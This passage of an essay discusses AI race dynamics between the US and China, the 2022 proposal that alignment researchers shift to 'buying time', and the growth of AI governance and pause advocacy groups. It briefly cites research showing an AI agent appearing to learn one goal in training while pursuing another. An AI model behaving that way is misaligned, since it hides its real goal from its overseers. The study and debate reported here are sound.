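- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each should pause if the other does.
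- Above 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other races.

If one country is ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the other country races to overtake it, as the race objection predicts.

How well the third result supports stopping alone depends on what "pausing" means. In this model, a country that pauses still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence before a racing rival, which describes slow and careful development better than a moratorium. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, racing against a racing rival would always be better in the model, however terrible the catastrophe. The second result is less affected by this problem because it concerns a pause by both sides. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral about a moratorium.

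Other assumptions lead to gloomier results. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) found that two countries end up sabotaging each other in a one-off game, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Changing a payoff in models like these can easily produce either a race or a truce. The models are most useful for showing what someone has to believe to think that racing is rational.

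### Belfield's mistaken races

A developer can also be wrong about what its rival is doing. Earlier in 2022, Haydn Belfield warned in *Are you really in a race?* that well-meaning people might support a sprint to AGI because they wrongly believed that a dangerous rival was sprinting too. He thought people had made this kind of mistake at least twice before.

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Hitler would get one first. Germany decided against a large bomb programme in June 1942. Its physicists expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The American project carried on, and its spending peaked at 0.4% of national income. Belfield thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade.

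In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks trying to prevent a surprise attack and turned down the pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect it. A new estimate in 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. Officials classified the estimate above top secret, which helped the false belief in a large Soviet arsenal persist.

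Belfield noticed the same urgency and sense of mission among people working on AI risk. He advised them to look for direct evidence that a rival is sprinting, such as top researchers who stop publishing or unusual purchases of computing power. He also advised them to be wary when somebody insists on secrecy, and reminded scientists that a sprint can't succeed without them.

Some readers thought Belfield was relying on hindsight, since in 1939 nobody could rule out a Nazi bomb and being second might have been disastrous. He agreed that the scientists were arguably right to start. Another reader pointed out that Belfield had chosen two cases that fit his argument and mentioned only in passing that the United States also underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Belfield replied that he was telling a cautionary tale and hadn't tried to show which mistake is more common.

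The cases are better evidence that racing is hard to stop, and they don't show that a feared race is usually imaginary. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and he was the only scientist who did. The United States didn't slow its missile programme after 1961 either. Someone who starts racing as a precaution, and plans to stop if the rival turns out not to be racing, should expect stopping to be difficult.

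### Whether the United States and China are in this game

Grace complained that people find the idea of a race very hard to let go of, and half expect an enemy to believe whatever would make the enemy race harder. She also pointed out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

China may not be racing toward AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that Chinese policy prioritizes long-term development, while American companies pursue superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly reports that limited resources and government priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) recommends that the United States prepare for a long effort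 to spread AI through the economy instead of a sprint to AGI.

Part of the American belief in a race comes from companies that benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting this belief in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI and global risk, wrote the Wire China article and worked on the research behind the Transformer one. Rendall and colleagues also rely on him, so these three sources are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

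There is also evidence that China is pursuing AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Chinese state builds computing centres and sets standards while expecting companies such as Alibaba to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. One executive's ambitions are not national policy, but American companies also began pursuing AGI without a government programme.

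In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear determined to reach superintelligence first. They saw less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and noted that the United States had relaxed some of its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be unusual for a country in an all-out race. But they warned that China might start racing if it came to believe that the United States was. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Grace's tables leave out this effect, because Alice's choice there does not affect Bob's. In a stag hunt the effect could be decisive, since an American race for superintelligence would give China a good reason to race too.

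The best argument for staying ahead is that whoever leads has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and "cash in" part of it on alignment when the danger was greatest. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first, and that an American government with a monopoly on superintelligence would care about alignment and not abuse its power. They doubt that the Trump administration cares enough. A lead helps safety only if its holders are willing to give up some of it, and the fear of China that justified building the lead would make that hard.

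Much now depends on what Chinese leaders and developers believe about the risk. In November 2026, days before Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that one specialist called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though the article didn't call for slowing down. At about the same time, the Chinese company Zhipu said it wanted its next model to train itself entirely. The blogger has the impression that Chinese AI companies have started to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. A company with that view probably thinks the chance of doom is low, and in Grace's games a player who thinks so builds no matter what the others do.

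## The proposal to buy time instead of doing alignment research

In November 2022, about seven weeks before Grace published her essay, Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez proposed that many alignment researchers switch to working on delaying AGI. Until a few months earlier, they had encouraged nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022) explains why they changed their minds.

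Buying time means work mainly intended to delay AGI so that others can use the added time. Larsen and colleagues thought about 20% of alignment researchers were doing this, and wanted 40 to 60% to do it. Among community-builders, who recruit and support people in the field, they wanted the share to rise from about 10% to between 20 and 40%. If there were about 300 alignment researchers, by one estimate at the time, another 60 to 120 of them would have had to switch to this work.

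They assumed that AGI was likely to arrive in 5 to 15 years, that alignment was unlikely to happen by default, and that current approaches to it probably wouldn't work.

### The four reasons for buying time

Larsen and colleagues gave four main reasons:

- One extra year before AGI gives every alignment researcher an extra year.
- Some kinds of delay add time just before AGI, when researchers can use it best.
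- Many people are better suited to buying time than to alignment research.
- The same work has other benefits, such as making companies readier to cooperate and to pay for safety.

Emrik, a commenter, used the first reason to calculate how long a delay must be to add more research than one person could do directly. Suppose *p* equally able people work on alignment and AGI is *n* years away. One person can contribute *n* years of research. If that person instead delays AGI by *m* years, the group gains *m* × *p* years of research, so delay is better when *m* × *p* is greater than *n*. With 300 researchers and ten years left, the person has to delay AGI by more than 10/300 of a year, or about 12 days. Emrik wrote that no single sentence had ever changed their mind so much or so fast, but later added that they had become substantially less optimistic about buying time.

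The test is easier for most researchers to pass if researchers differ greatly in ability. Larsen and colleagues thought the best were plausibly more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median researcher. Suppose 15 of the 300 are each 50 times as productive as the other 285. Together the 300 do as much as 1,035 ordinary researchers, so an ordinary researcher breaks even by delaying AGI by about eight and a half hours for each year of effort, while one of the best 15 would have to delay it by nearly 18 days. Larsen and colleagues therefore advised people with a reasonable chance of being among the best to stay in alignment research, and said that people can often tell whether they have that chance after 6 to 12 months of trying.

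One commenter thought the proposal would take away people whom alignment research needed. The skills that Larsen and colleagues listed for buying time included designing experiments, building on other people's ideas and doing ordinary machine-learning research. The commenter pointed out that these are the skills of a good empirical researcher, and that somebody has to test what the theorists invent. Emrik objected that a good alignment idea makes other researchers more productive as it spreads, so research done early may be worth more than its share of the total.

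People may also differ greatly in their talent for buying time. Emrik expected this because people who already have influence find it easier to gain more. Larsen and colleagues acknowledged that building good tests for dangerous models might depend more on exceptional talent than some routine alignment research does. The eight and a half hours is a low threshold, but it isn't obvious that an ordinary researcher can delay AGI by even that much.

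### How worried companies would slow down

Larsen and colleagues thought timelines depended largely on how worried people at AI companies were and whether they had practical steps to take. A company whose leaders were worried and knew what to do would train fewer large models, publish fewer advances, make agreements with its competitors and be slower to deploy AGI. They estimated, for example, that Google's PaLM would have been about 15% slower if a method of running parts of the network in parallel had stayed unpublished.

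Beth Barnes was leading a project to develop tests that would show when a model might be dangerous. The hope was that a company would run the tests, find something alarming and delay the model's release. If the results were convincing enough, several companies would slow down, delaying AGI by years. Larsen and colleagues admitted that much of the benefit might come from stopping the dangerous release itself, with the added time as a side effect.

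They also wanted more papers that tested theoretical worries on real systems. In one, Lauro Langosco and others showed that an AI agent can appear to learn one goal in training while learning another. Theorists had already predicted this, but machine-learning researchers may find an experiment more persuasive than an argument.

More worried companies might also accept a higher "alignment tax", meaning they would give up more to make a system safe. Karnofsky had proposed precautions for a fictional company, Magma. Larsen and colleagues estimated that if OpenAI or DeepMind developed AGI within a few years, the company would have only about a 20% chance of taking any given one.

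### A year now or a year just before AGI

They think the most valuable delay would come at the last moment. In their example, AI progress continues as normal until a company is about to deploy a model that could improve itself into transformative AI. A test then reveals that the model is misaligned, and the company slows down and warns other companies.

By then the field would have more alignment researchers with a better understanding of the problem. They would also know what kind of system they had to align and could use powerful AI assistants, which might make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable as a year in 2022. A general slowdown in 2022 would give the field another year to grow and learn, but not another year with nearly finished systems. Moving people out of alignment research would also reduce what the field learned in the meantime.

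Any added year helps with research in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Hiring more researchers doesn't speed up this kind of research much.

A reader asked how added time can come "later", since every delay makes AGI arrive later. Added time counts as later when developers already have more advanced systems to study. Suppose AGI arrives in 2033 either way. Companies could make slow progress throughout, or they could have nearly finished systems by 2031 and spend two years studying them. Alignment researchers have the same number of years in both cases, but they probably learn more in the second.

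Another commenter, Mau, objected that talk of "buying time" obscures this distinction. If cautious companies slow down now by giving up their lead, they may have less time just before AGI. For example, if a month in that final period is worth five months now, a measure that adds six months now but removes two from the final period is a net loss equivalent to four months now.

In *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman agrees that a company can't use the same lead twice, but argues that early and late delay mostly don't conflict. A policy that slows dangerous AI now would make similar policies more likely later. A policy's effect depends largely on which companies it slows. A temporary ban on training runs above a certain size lets weaker companies catch up with the leaders. Making computing power more expensive slows everyone about equally, and keeping new methods from spreading mostly slows the companies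 that are behind.

Larsen and two colleagues guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and perhaps a few others were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. Larsen thought the danger of losing this lead was the strongest argument against buying time. All three accepted the danger because they thought most of the chance of doom came from nobody having a solution to alignment. Someone who expects researchers to find a solution but fears that a careless company won't use it should be much less willing to slow careful companies.

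An overhang could also shorten the final period, because developers who scale up quickly after a delay may take only months to pass through the stages that researchers most want to study. Some overhang existed even without a delay. In April 2023, the final training run of a large language model cost about $40 million, very little for technology companies worth around a trillion dollars.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* concludes that reducing one kind of overhang increases another, so people can't reduce every kind at once. It also concludes that investing more to reach advanced AI sooner would probably make the final rise in capabilities faster. So the overhang objection is a reason to choose the form of a delay carefully, but it isn't a good reason to speed AI up.

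Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also worries about overhangs, but thinks the first few years of a pause would be the most valuable for alignment research. He guesses that the early gains from the easiest research would outweigh the other risks of waiting. He still rejects the idea that the AI safety community should effectively give up on technical progress and work almost exclusively on restraint. He wants AI systems to do much of the alignment research, but people first have to learn how to make those systems safe. Larsen and colleagues' argument for late delay also depends on making AI systems safe, because AI assistants make the final year more valuable only if researchers can trust them.

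### Linch's ratio

Linch, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the proposal intuitively appealing but couldn't reconcile it with the relative sizes of the two fields. Perhaps 300 people were researching alignment, while about 30,000 were trying to advance AI capabilities. Buying time therefore seemed to Linch about 100 times less efficient on average than alignment research, so a person should choose it only if they were about 100 times better at delaying AI than at alignment research.

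The ratio follows if everyone in each field contributes equally. One more alignment researcher adds 1/300 to a year's progress, which is worth as much as delaying AGI by 1/300 of a year, or 1.2 days. Persuading one capabilities researcher to stop for a year slows that field by 1/30,000, which delays AGI by about 17.5 minutes. To do as much good as a year of alignment research, a person would have to persuade 100 capabilities researchers to stop for a year.

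Emrik replied that the number of capabilities researchers cancels out because it makes alignment research and buying time equally less likely to succeed. On this view, a person needs to gain only about 0.3% of a year for each year spent. Linch answered that companies would gladly adopt a cheap safety method, whereas a request to stop building AGI goes directly against their interests. People should be harder to persuade the more of a stake they have in AGI.

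Emrik was right that the target of 1.2 days is the same whether there are 3,000 capabilities researchers or 100,000. But Linch was asking how hard it is to gain those 1.2 days, which probably does depend on the number of researchers. Emrik conceded that Linch had some fair points, though a good argument can also reach more people in a larger field.

Counting the researchers differently resolves little. Max Clarke, another commenter, thought only about 30 people were really advancing alignment and perhaps 3,000 capabilities. That is still 100 capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher, but the other 270 alignment researchers could try to influence those 3,000, or about 11 people each. Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers, which raises the ratio to more than 300.

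The assumption of equal influence matters more than any of these counts. Company leaders decide which models thousands of other people train and release, and Grace guessed that convincing ten leaders might be enough for a decent slowdown. If ten people spend two years trying, they give up 20 person-years of alignment research, which would have been worth 20/300 of a year's delay. They therefore break even if they have about a 7% chance of delaying AGI by a year. If the added year comes just before AGI and is worth five ordinary years, a 1.3% chance is enough.

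Those percentages leave out the chance of making things worse. If the ten people are as likely to bring AGI forward by a year as to delay it by one, they achieve nothing on average, even if there are few leaders to persuade. Clarke, like Byrnes, feared that clumsy attempts could turn machine-learning researchers against cooperating later. A reader replied that alignment research can backfire too, because work that began as alignment research had often advanced capabilities, and gave OpenAI as the main example.

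Persuading a leader to slow down may not delay AI by much. Koen Holtman, an alignment researcher, pointed out that when one company withheld its latest model, another soon released an equally good one for anyone to use. He advised people who feared a company would soon invent AGI to focus on its management rather than its researchers. But he put more hope in the customers who use AI and the officials who could regulate them.

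### Which people should take which actions

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, mainly objected that he rarely saw advocates of buying time think about whom to persuade. In a conversation with Larsen that Wasil moderated, he compared buying time to selling software to hospitals. A seller can advertise in medical magazines, but it is more efficient to go through the hospitals one at a time, find out who decides what software to buy, and talk to those people. Likewise, he argued, someone who wants AI companies to stop publishing advances should find out who makes that decision and carefully explain the reasons to them. Wentworth thought 80% of the value of buying time came from identifying and reaching the right people.

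Larsen agreed, but still thought it was worth persuading ordinary employees. He believed OpenAI had only about a hundred, so good arguments would soon reach the leaders. Wentworth accepted that it was possible to talk to all hundred people, but doubted that this was an efficient way to change any particular decision. He compared it to a novice programmer who spends a week making a slow program 0.3% faster, when finding the slow part first could have doubled its speed.

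Larsen imagined how an ordinary employee might make a difference. Someone at OpenAI runs tests while a model is training and sees its abilities rising far past human level. The employee stops the training and shows the company's leaders a graph. OpenAI warns DeepMind, both companies stop enlarging their models, and they use their lead of about six months to solve alignment with the roughly human-level systems they already have.

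Larsen's main specific goal for OpenAI at the time was to get it to stop publishing capabilities research. He couldn't predict which later decisions would matter, so he hoped to improve the whole company's judgement in advance. Wentworth found this worrying, because people who can't name the decision they want to influence have little reason to think they are talking to the right employees. He also thought organisations of more than about a hundred people almost never act sensibly as a whole, even if their staff are very able. If a company rewards teams for passing a safety test, for example, some will learn to game it, whereas a promise not to publish is easier to check.

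Wentworth used Elon Musk as a cautionary example about persuasion in general. Musk was one of the first famous people whom advocates convinced that AI could be catastrophic, and he responded by helping to fund OpenAI. According to Wentworth, it was not unusual to think this had done more harm than all of the community's other outreach had done good. This is only one case, but it shows how a single successful conversation can cancel many hours of delay.

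### Shah's objections to wide outreach

A week after their first post, the same three people listed seven ways to delay AGI in *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022), which Wasil and Jimenez signed with their usernames. They thought the most important were direct outreach, demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and events that brought safety researchers together with the people building AGI. They thought one or two very good teams could run the events and five or more could work on demonstrations.

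Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at DeepMind, went through the list in a comment. He thought that about half of the proposals would probably do harm if many people tried them. He liked the other half, but thought the way to do them was to join a company's safety or governance team.

| Proposal | How it would buy time | Shah's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talk to AGI researchers | Some have never heard the main arguments, and others have doubts that a conversation could answer | Probably harmful on a large scale, because few people can make the case well |
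| Write papers that make the risk more concrete | Many researchers want evidence from real systems | Good if one of the few people with a sound argument writes them |
| Demonstrate dangerous behaviour | A company might hold back a model that fails | Probably harmful on a large scale, because the most popular demonstration won't be the most accurate |
| Find flaws in alignment proposals | Researchers who trust a proposal may become more careful | Worth doing for other reasons, but may make alignment researchers look confused |
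| Hold joint events | People at different companies may come to trust one another | Easier for alignment teams inside the companies |
| Support companies' safety teams | The teams can push for slower and more careful development | Good, by joining them |
| Develop safety standards | Companies can adopt rules that slow everyone | Good, by joining the teams or working closely with them |

Shah had some evidence for his pessimism about outreach. He had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on AI alignment, and only two gave an argument that he didn't consider clearly flawed. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, seemed to do what its users wanted whenever it could, and many of the people he asked couldn't explain why a larger version wouldn't do the same. Shah guessed that about 50 people in the world could make a sound case, or 20 if they had to write it down in advance.

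He didn't want to gain time by spreading a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs" about AGI. People who accept a bad argument for caution may work on useless solutions. They may also be cautious about the wrong thing, for instance by keeping AI away from nuclear weapons while ignoring the general-purpose models that alignment researchers worry about. *Ways to buy time* approvingly quotes a related concern from Habryka. He thought outreach had led people to distort the arguments to fit them into machine-learning papers, and that some readers had concluded that OpenAI had already aligned its language models.

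Nineteen people is a small sample, and Shah was the only judge. One alignment researcher replied that most people had never practised making the case, and could perhaps learn to do it in one to three months. Shah doubted that most of them would try. Another commenter, LawrenceC, placed more value than Shah did on a general sense that AI risk was real, but agreed that the average attempt at direct outreach would probably be slightly harmful. This is a serious problem for a plan that would move dozens of people into outreach, though a few skilled advocates could still do a lot of good.

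### Had the field already done this?

Jan Kulveit complained that the first post read like AI governance and AI strategy "reinvented under a different name". He did not think it promising that people with substantial experience in AI safety had discovered these subjects only in late 2022, apparently without coordinating with those already working on them. He suspected that anyone such a post could persuade to leave technical research was a poor candidate for ambitious attempts to buy time. He feared an influx of people who understood neither the technical nor the strategic problem.

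Larsen and colleagues had acknowledged that they knew less about governance and that some of their ideas might already be familiar to people in that field. One reply to Kulveit defended them, arguing that everyone was still confused about governance and that many governance papers were political advocacy presented as research. As a compromise, Mau recommended at least ten hours of reading and ten hours of conversation before starting, to learn about subjects such as the chip supply chain and competition law, which might make it illegal for companies to agree to slow down.

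Mau also thought the post neglected governments, which could restrain a company that ignored every appeal. Larsen's later proposals went well beyond persuading companies. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that he and five others had written an AI Futures Project plan to delay superintelligence to 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more open.

Another reader doubted the proposal's starting figure of 20% and estimated that, under such a broad definition, close to half of the alignment community was already buying time, even if most of them had a different main aim. Safety staff at AI companies could persuade their managers not to deploy a dangerous system, and researchers who documented failures gave everyone a reason for caution. If that estimate was right, the field had already reached the proposal's target of 40 to 60%.

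## How governance work and its organisations grew

Kulveit was right that AI governance already existed as a field in late 2022. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Yale University in 2016 and published its first research agenda in 2018, according to GovAI's *U.S. AI Policy Program*. It became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Its founders thought AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades, a premise that GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes as speculative at the time. Their case for studying the subject didn't depend on a short timeline or a high chance of doom.

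Much of the work in this field isn't meant to slow AI. GovAI wants to help governments and companies make better decisions about AI, which might sometimes mean going faster. Others write standards, tell officials what the newest models can do, or help governments hire staff who understand the technology. Someone who wants AGI to arrive sooner could support all of this work.

### Five kinds of governance work

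Researchers try to find out which rules would work. GovAI's researchers wrote or contributed to more than 60 pieces of work between January 2023 and March 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024). One report argued that some models likely to appear soon might be too dangerous to release for anyone to use and modify. Another proposed that companies renting out computing power should check who their customers are, much as banks do.

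Testers measure what a model can do and how it behaves. A bad result slows AI development only if the company has promised to act on it or a government can force the company to act.

Company policy covers the rules that developers adopt for themselves. GovAI surveyed experts on 50 statements about what AGI companies should do. *Coordinated Pausing* cited this survey when discussing support for a pause.

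Work on government policy includes drafting bills, briefing officials and taking government jobs. GovAI lent staff to the British technology department in 2023, when the country was setting up its AI Safety Institute and hosting the first global AI Safety Summit.

Public campaigners try to change what voters will accept and what companies can get away with. They are the most likely to openly ask for a slowdown.

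Some organisations are hard to place on one side or the other. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, wrote in 2025 that the group was not advocating a pause but thought the government should be able to impose one. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new government office block the release of any system whose audit it found unsatisfactory. Because the bill would have delayed some releases, it is hard to distinguish from a proposal to slow AI.

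### Who started what, and when

The table covers organisations founded before, during and after the alarm of 2022. Most of the staff numbers come from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates how many full-time staff worked on AI safety at each organisation in September 2025.

| Organisation | Began | Main work | Later history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 2000 | Alignment research | Turned to advocacy in 2024 |
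| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Research at Oxford on risks to humanity | Closed in 2024 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Public campaigning | About 10 staff |
| GovAI | 2016 | Research and training | About 40 staff |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Research and advocacy | About 10 staff |
| Conjecture | 2022 | Alignment research | About 10 staff |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Data and forecasts about AI | About 25 staff |
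| METR | 2023 | Testing models | About 31 staff |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Public campaigning | About 20 staff |
| AI Policy Institute | 2023 | Government policy | About 1 staff member |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2023 | Policy research and training | Hired 10 people in 2025 |
| Center for AI Policy | 2023 | Lobbying Congress | Closed in 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Forecasts and scenarios | Team of seven in December 2026 |

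METR began as Beth Barnes's testing project inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded in 2021, before becoming a separate organisation. Existing organisations also changed what they did. The Center for AI Safety, for example, registered its first federal lobbyist in 2023, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

The closures had little to do with declining concern about AI. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, closed after years of conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty over the institute's administration. MIRI still exists, but the count lists its old research programme as closed in 2024 and its advocacy work as a new organisation.

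The founders of the newer groups mostly gave two reasons for starting them: AI was dangerous, and officials suddenly wanted help with it. IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* says the institute's mission is to reduce the risks of developing and deploying advanced AI, a purpose that makes sense almost regardless of when such AI arrives. Daniel Colson, a 30-year-old entrepreneur, launched the AI Policy Institute in August 2023 to look for "political solutions" to possible catastrophes.

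The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) advertised that September for someone to help found a new project. It said that people by then had a fairly clear career path into alignment research and, increasingly, governance research, but not into direct work on American AI policy, even though policymakers were increasingly being asked to deal with the risks.

GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that policymakers had "quite abruptly" woken up to the possibility that AI could transform the world. Governments and companies felt pressure to act but didn't know what to do, and they struggled to hire anyone who did. GovAI already had researchers and a training programme, so it could expand without changing its purpose.

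None of these statements depends on a particular date for AGI. This is weak evidence of what the founders believed, because announcements meant to attract staff and donors have to appeal to people with different timelines. The Center for AI Policy is easier to judge because its first chief executive, Thomas Larsen, had published his assumptions less than a year earlier.

### The collapse of FTX

New governance groups also needed money, and in November 2022 they lost a major source of it, the Future Fund. The fund was the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by the prominent effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, and had started making grants that February. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, days after Larsen and colleagues published their proposal to buy time and 19 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would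 probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

The damage went beyond FTX's own grants, as other grant-makers became slower and more cautious for several months. Experimental projects probably suffered the most, including many in developing countries, where money had recently been fairly easy to get. Young organisers there often helped pay their families' bills, so they couldn't go months without an income. Some projects received a grant only after the people who were going to run them had moved on.

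AI safety's reputation also suffered because many people associated it with effective altruism and therefore with Bankman-Fried. A few professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico warned newcomers that the work resembled a doomsday cult and wasn't rigorous. Some organisers responded by arguing that the field should expand into new countries more slowly.

Attention to AI risk recovered faster than funding. After the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which urged AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months, AI risk became much easier to discuss with people who would have found the subject strange a few months before. Open Philanthropy gradually resumed its grants but held projects to a higher standard than in 2022.

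Established organisations had more secure funding than new ones. GovAI depended on a few large donors, the largest of which was Open Philanthropy, but they had committed money for several years at a time. GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, its most productive year until then. A new group had no such commitments and few other places to ask if Open Philanthropy turned it down.

### Thomas Larsen's route to Congress

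Larsen is a clear example of the move from alignment research to governance. He had worked on alignment at MIRI, and in August 2022 he and Eli Lifland published a survey of what everyone in technical alignment was doing and why. By November he was arguing that many of those people should work on buying time instead of technical research. In August 2023 he announced the Center for AI Policy.

The November proposal was mostly about persuading AI companies, but the new organisation focused almost entirely on the American government. In its launch announcement, it said it aimed to give the government a "stop button for AI". It had already proposed legislation to create a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware, license advanced systems and report to Congress on the companies' progress. In a clear emergency, the authority could shut down development of the most advanced AI. Developers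 would also be liable for extreme harms even if nobody could prove they had been careless.

The announcement gave two reasons for all this. First, the founders believed preventing a catastrophe would probably require governments to stop unsafe AI development for several years. To do that, governments would have to secure computing resources, understand the risks and be ready to shut projects down. This was the same argument for buying time, but it relied on Congress rather than the companies. Second, the founders wanted to pass a law while politicians were interested. Other organisations were developing ideas and gathering influence for later, but the Center for AI Policy wanted to write bills immediately and tell lawmakers plainly that the reason was the risk of extinction.

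Larsen wanted governments to be able to stop AI because of the alarm of 2022, and he thought he could get a law passed in 2023 largely because of the political interest that followed ChatGPT. Neither would probably have been enough on its own. Larsen already wanted to delay AGI in November 2022, but he was then trying to do it through OpenAI and DeepMind.

The Center for AI Policy also roughly followed Wentworth's advice to find the particular people who make a decision. For a new law, these include the staff who write it and the legislators whose votes decide it. The group held half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and the Senate. Green-Lowe was startled by how many of them had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe.

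It had very few resources. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and most of them left soon after the first professional hires. Green-Lowe joined to write legislation but also ended up managing staff, recruiting and writing grant applications. The group averaged about six people and did not reach its full size of ten until January 2025.

In under two years, it held 20 events and 406 meetings with congressional offices. At one event in February 2025, students from 14 universities demonstrated dangerous uses of AI to congressional staff. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, such as giving a safety office more power or protecting its officials' financial independence. None of those bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. In April 2025, the group rewrote its own model bill to appeal to Republicans.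 The new version relied more on private auditors and less on regulators.

Most of these figures measure effort. A meeting shows only that someone had time for it, and an improvement to a failed bill matters only if someone revives the text. Green-Lowe thought the real benefit would come later. If an AI accident frightened Congress into considering strong legislation, the same staff would ask his group for advice. That is plausible, but the group would have to survive until then.

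Green-Lowe appealed for donations to the Center for AI Policy in 2025 and warned that it would have to close within 30 days. Its *AI Policy Weekly #77* confirmed that the group was winding down and listed the work its staff had rushed to finish. One staff member had just completed an estimate of what the model bill would cost the government and the private sector.

The group was partly to blame. It hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its members disagreed about its direction, and two of the founding team left early. Lobbying was also hard to fund. By one estimate, it received less than 3% of the money spent on AI safety. Many donors worry that a clumsy campaign could turn AI into a partisan issue or lead to a bad law, whereas a poor research project usually just wastes its grant. Under American tax law, donors also can't deduct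 gifts to a group that mainly lobbies, and many foundations can't give to one at all.

The donors' caution is reasonable if AGI is decades away, but harder to defend for someone who expects transformative AI within five years, because somebody has to take research to Congress and there may be no time to build a lobbying organisation later.

Larsen is now a research lead at the AI Futures Project. He helped write its scenario *AI 2027*, which Vice President JD Vance read, according to Axios. He also led the writing of its plan to delay superintelligence to 2040, which *AI 2040* describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in. The plan also spreads power among more companies and countries. It asks the two rival governments for a ten-year delay, while in 2022 Larsen was hoping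 for perhaps a few years.

### Campaigning in public

The Center for AI Policy wanted to be explicit about the risk of extinction, but it worked mainly through private meetings. PauseAI and a more confrontational group, Stop AI, protested in public. In 2025 a handful of activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence, as Transformer reported. One of them, Michael Trazzi, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week. He had been to a small, brief PauseAI protest and concluded that a company would ignore anything that lasted only a day.

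PauseAI's protests have often been very small. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Most organisations in the field can recruit from the existing community, but public campaigners have to find supporters elsewhere. Many of those supporters will care more about jobs, copyright or data centres than about extinction. PauseAI US welcomes them as long as they agree with its proposed solutions.

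Critics fear that such a movement will be hard to steer. The writer Anton Leicht argued that it would push simplistic or unworkable proposals and associate serious organisations with people the public regards as cranks. Late in 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after somebody in Stop AI allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

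Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements at Social Change Lab, thinks a radical group can help or harm the moderates around it. As an example of help, she cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the protests and the group judged that it had failed, but moderate organisations gained ground and won changes in policy. One case can't show how often this happens. Unlike campaigners on AI, those for home insulation also didn't face an industry spending over $100 million on elections to oppose them. Investors and technology executives launched a network of political committees with that much money in August 2025.

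Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which overcame a powerful industry by combining public support with pressure on Parliament. The campaign took twenty years from the founding of its main committee to the ban on the trade in 1807, and about thirty more to abolish slavery itself. If AGI is a few years away, a campaign this slow will finish far too late.

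### How much the field grew

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people in governance, advocacy and other non-technical AI safety work grew fivefold between 2022 and 2025, from about 100 to 500. It estimates that the number of technical staff doubled over the same period, from 300 to 600.

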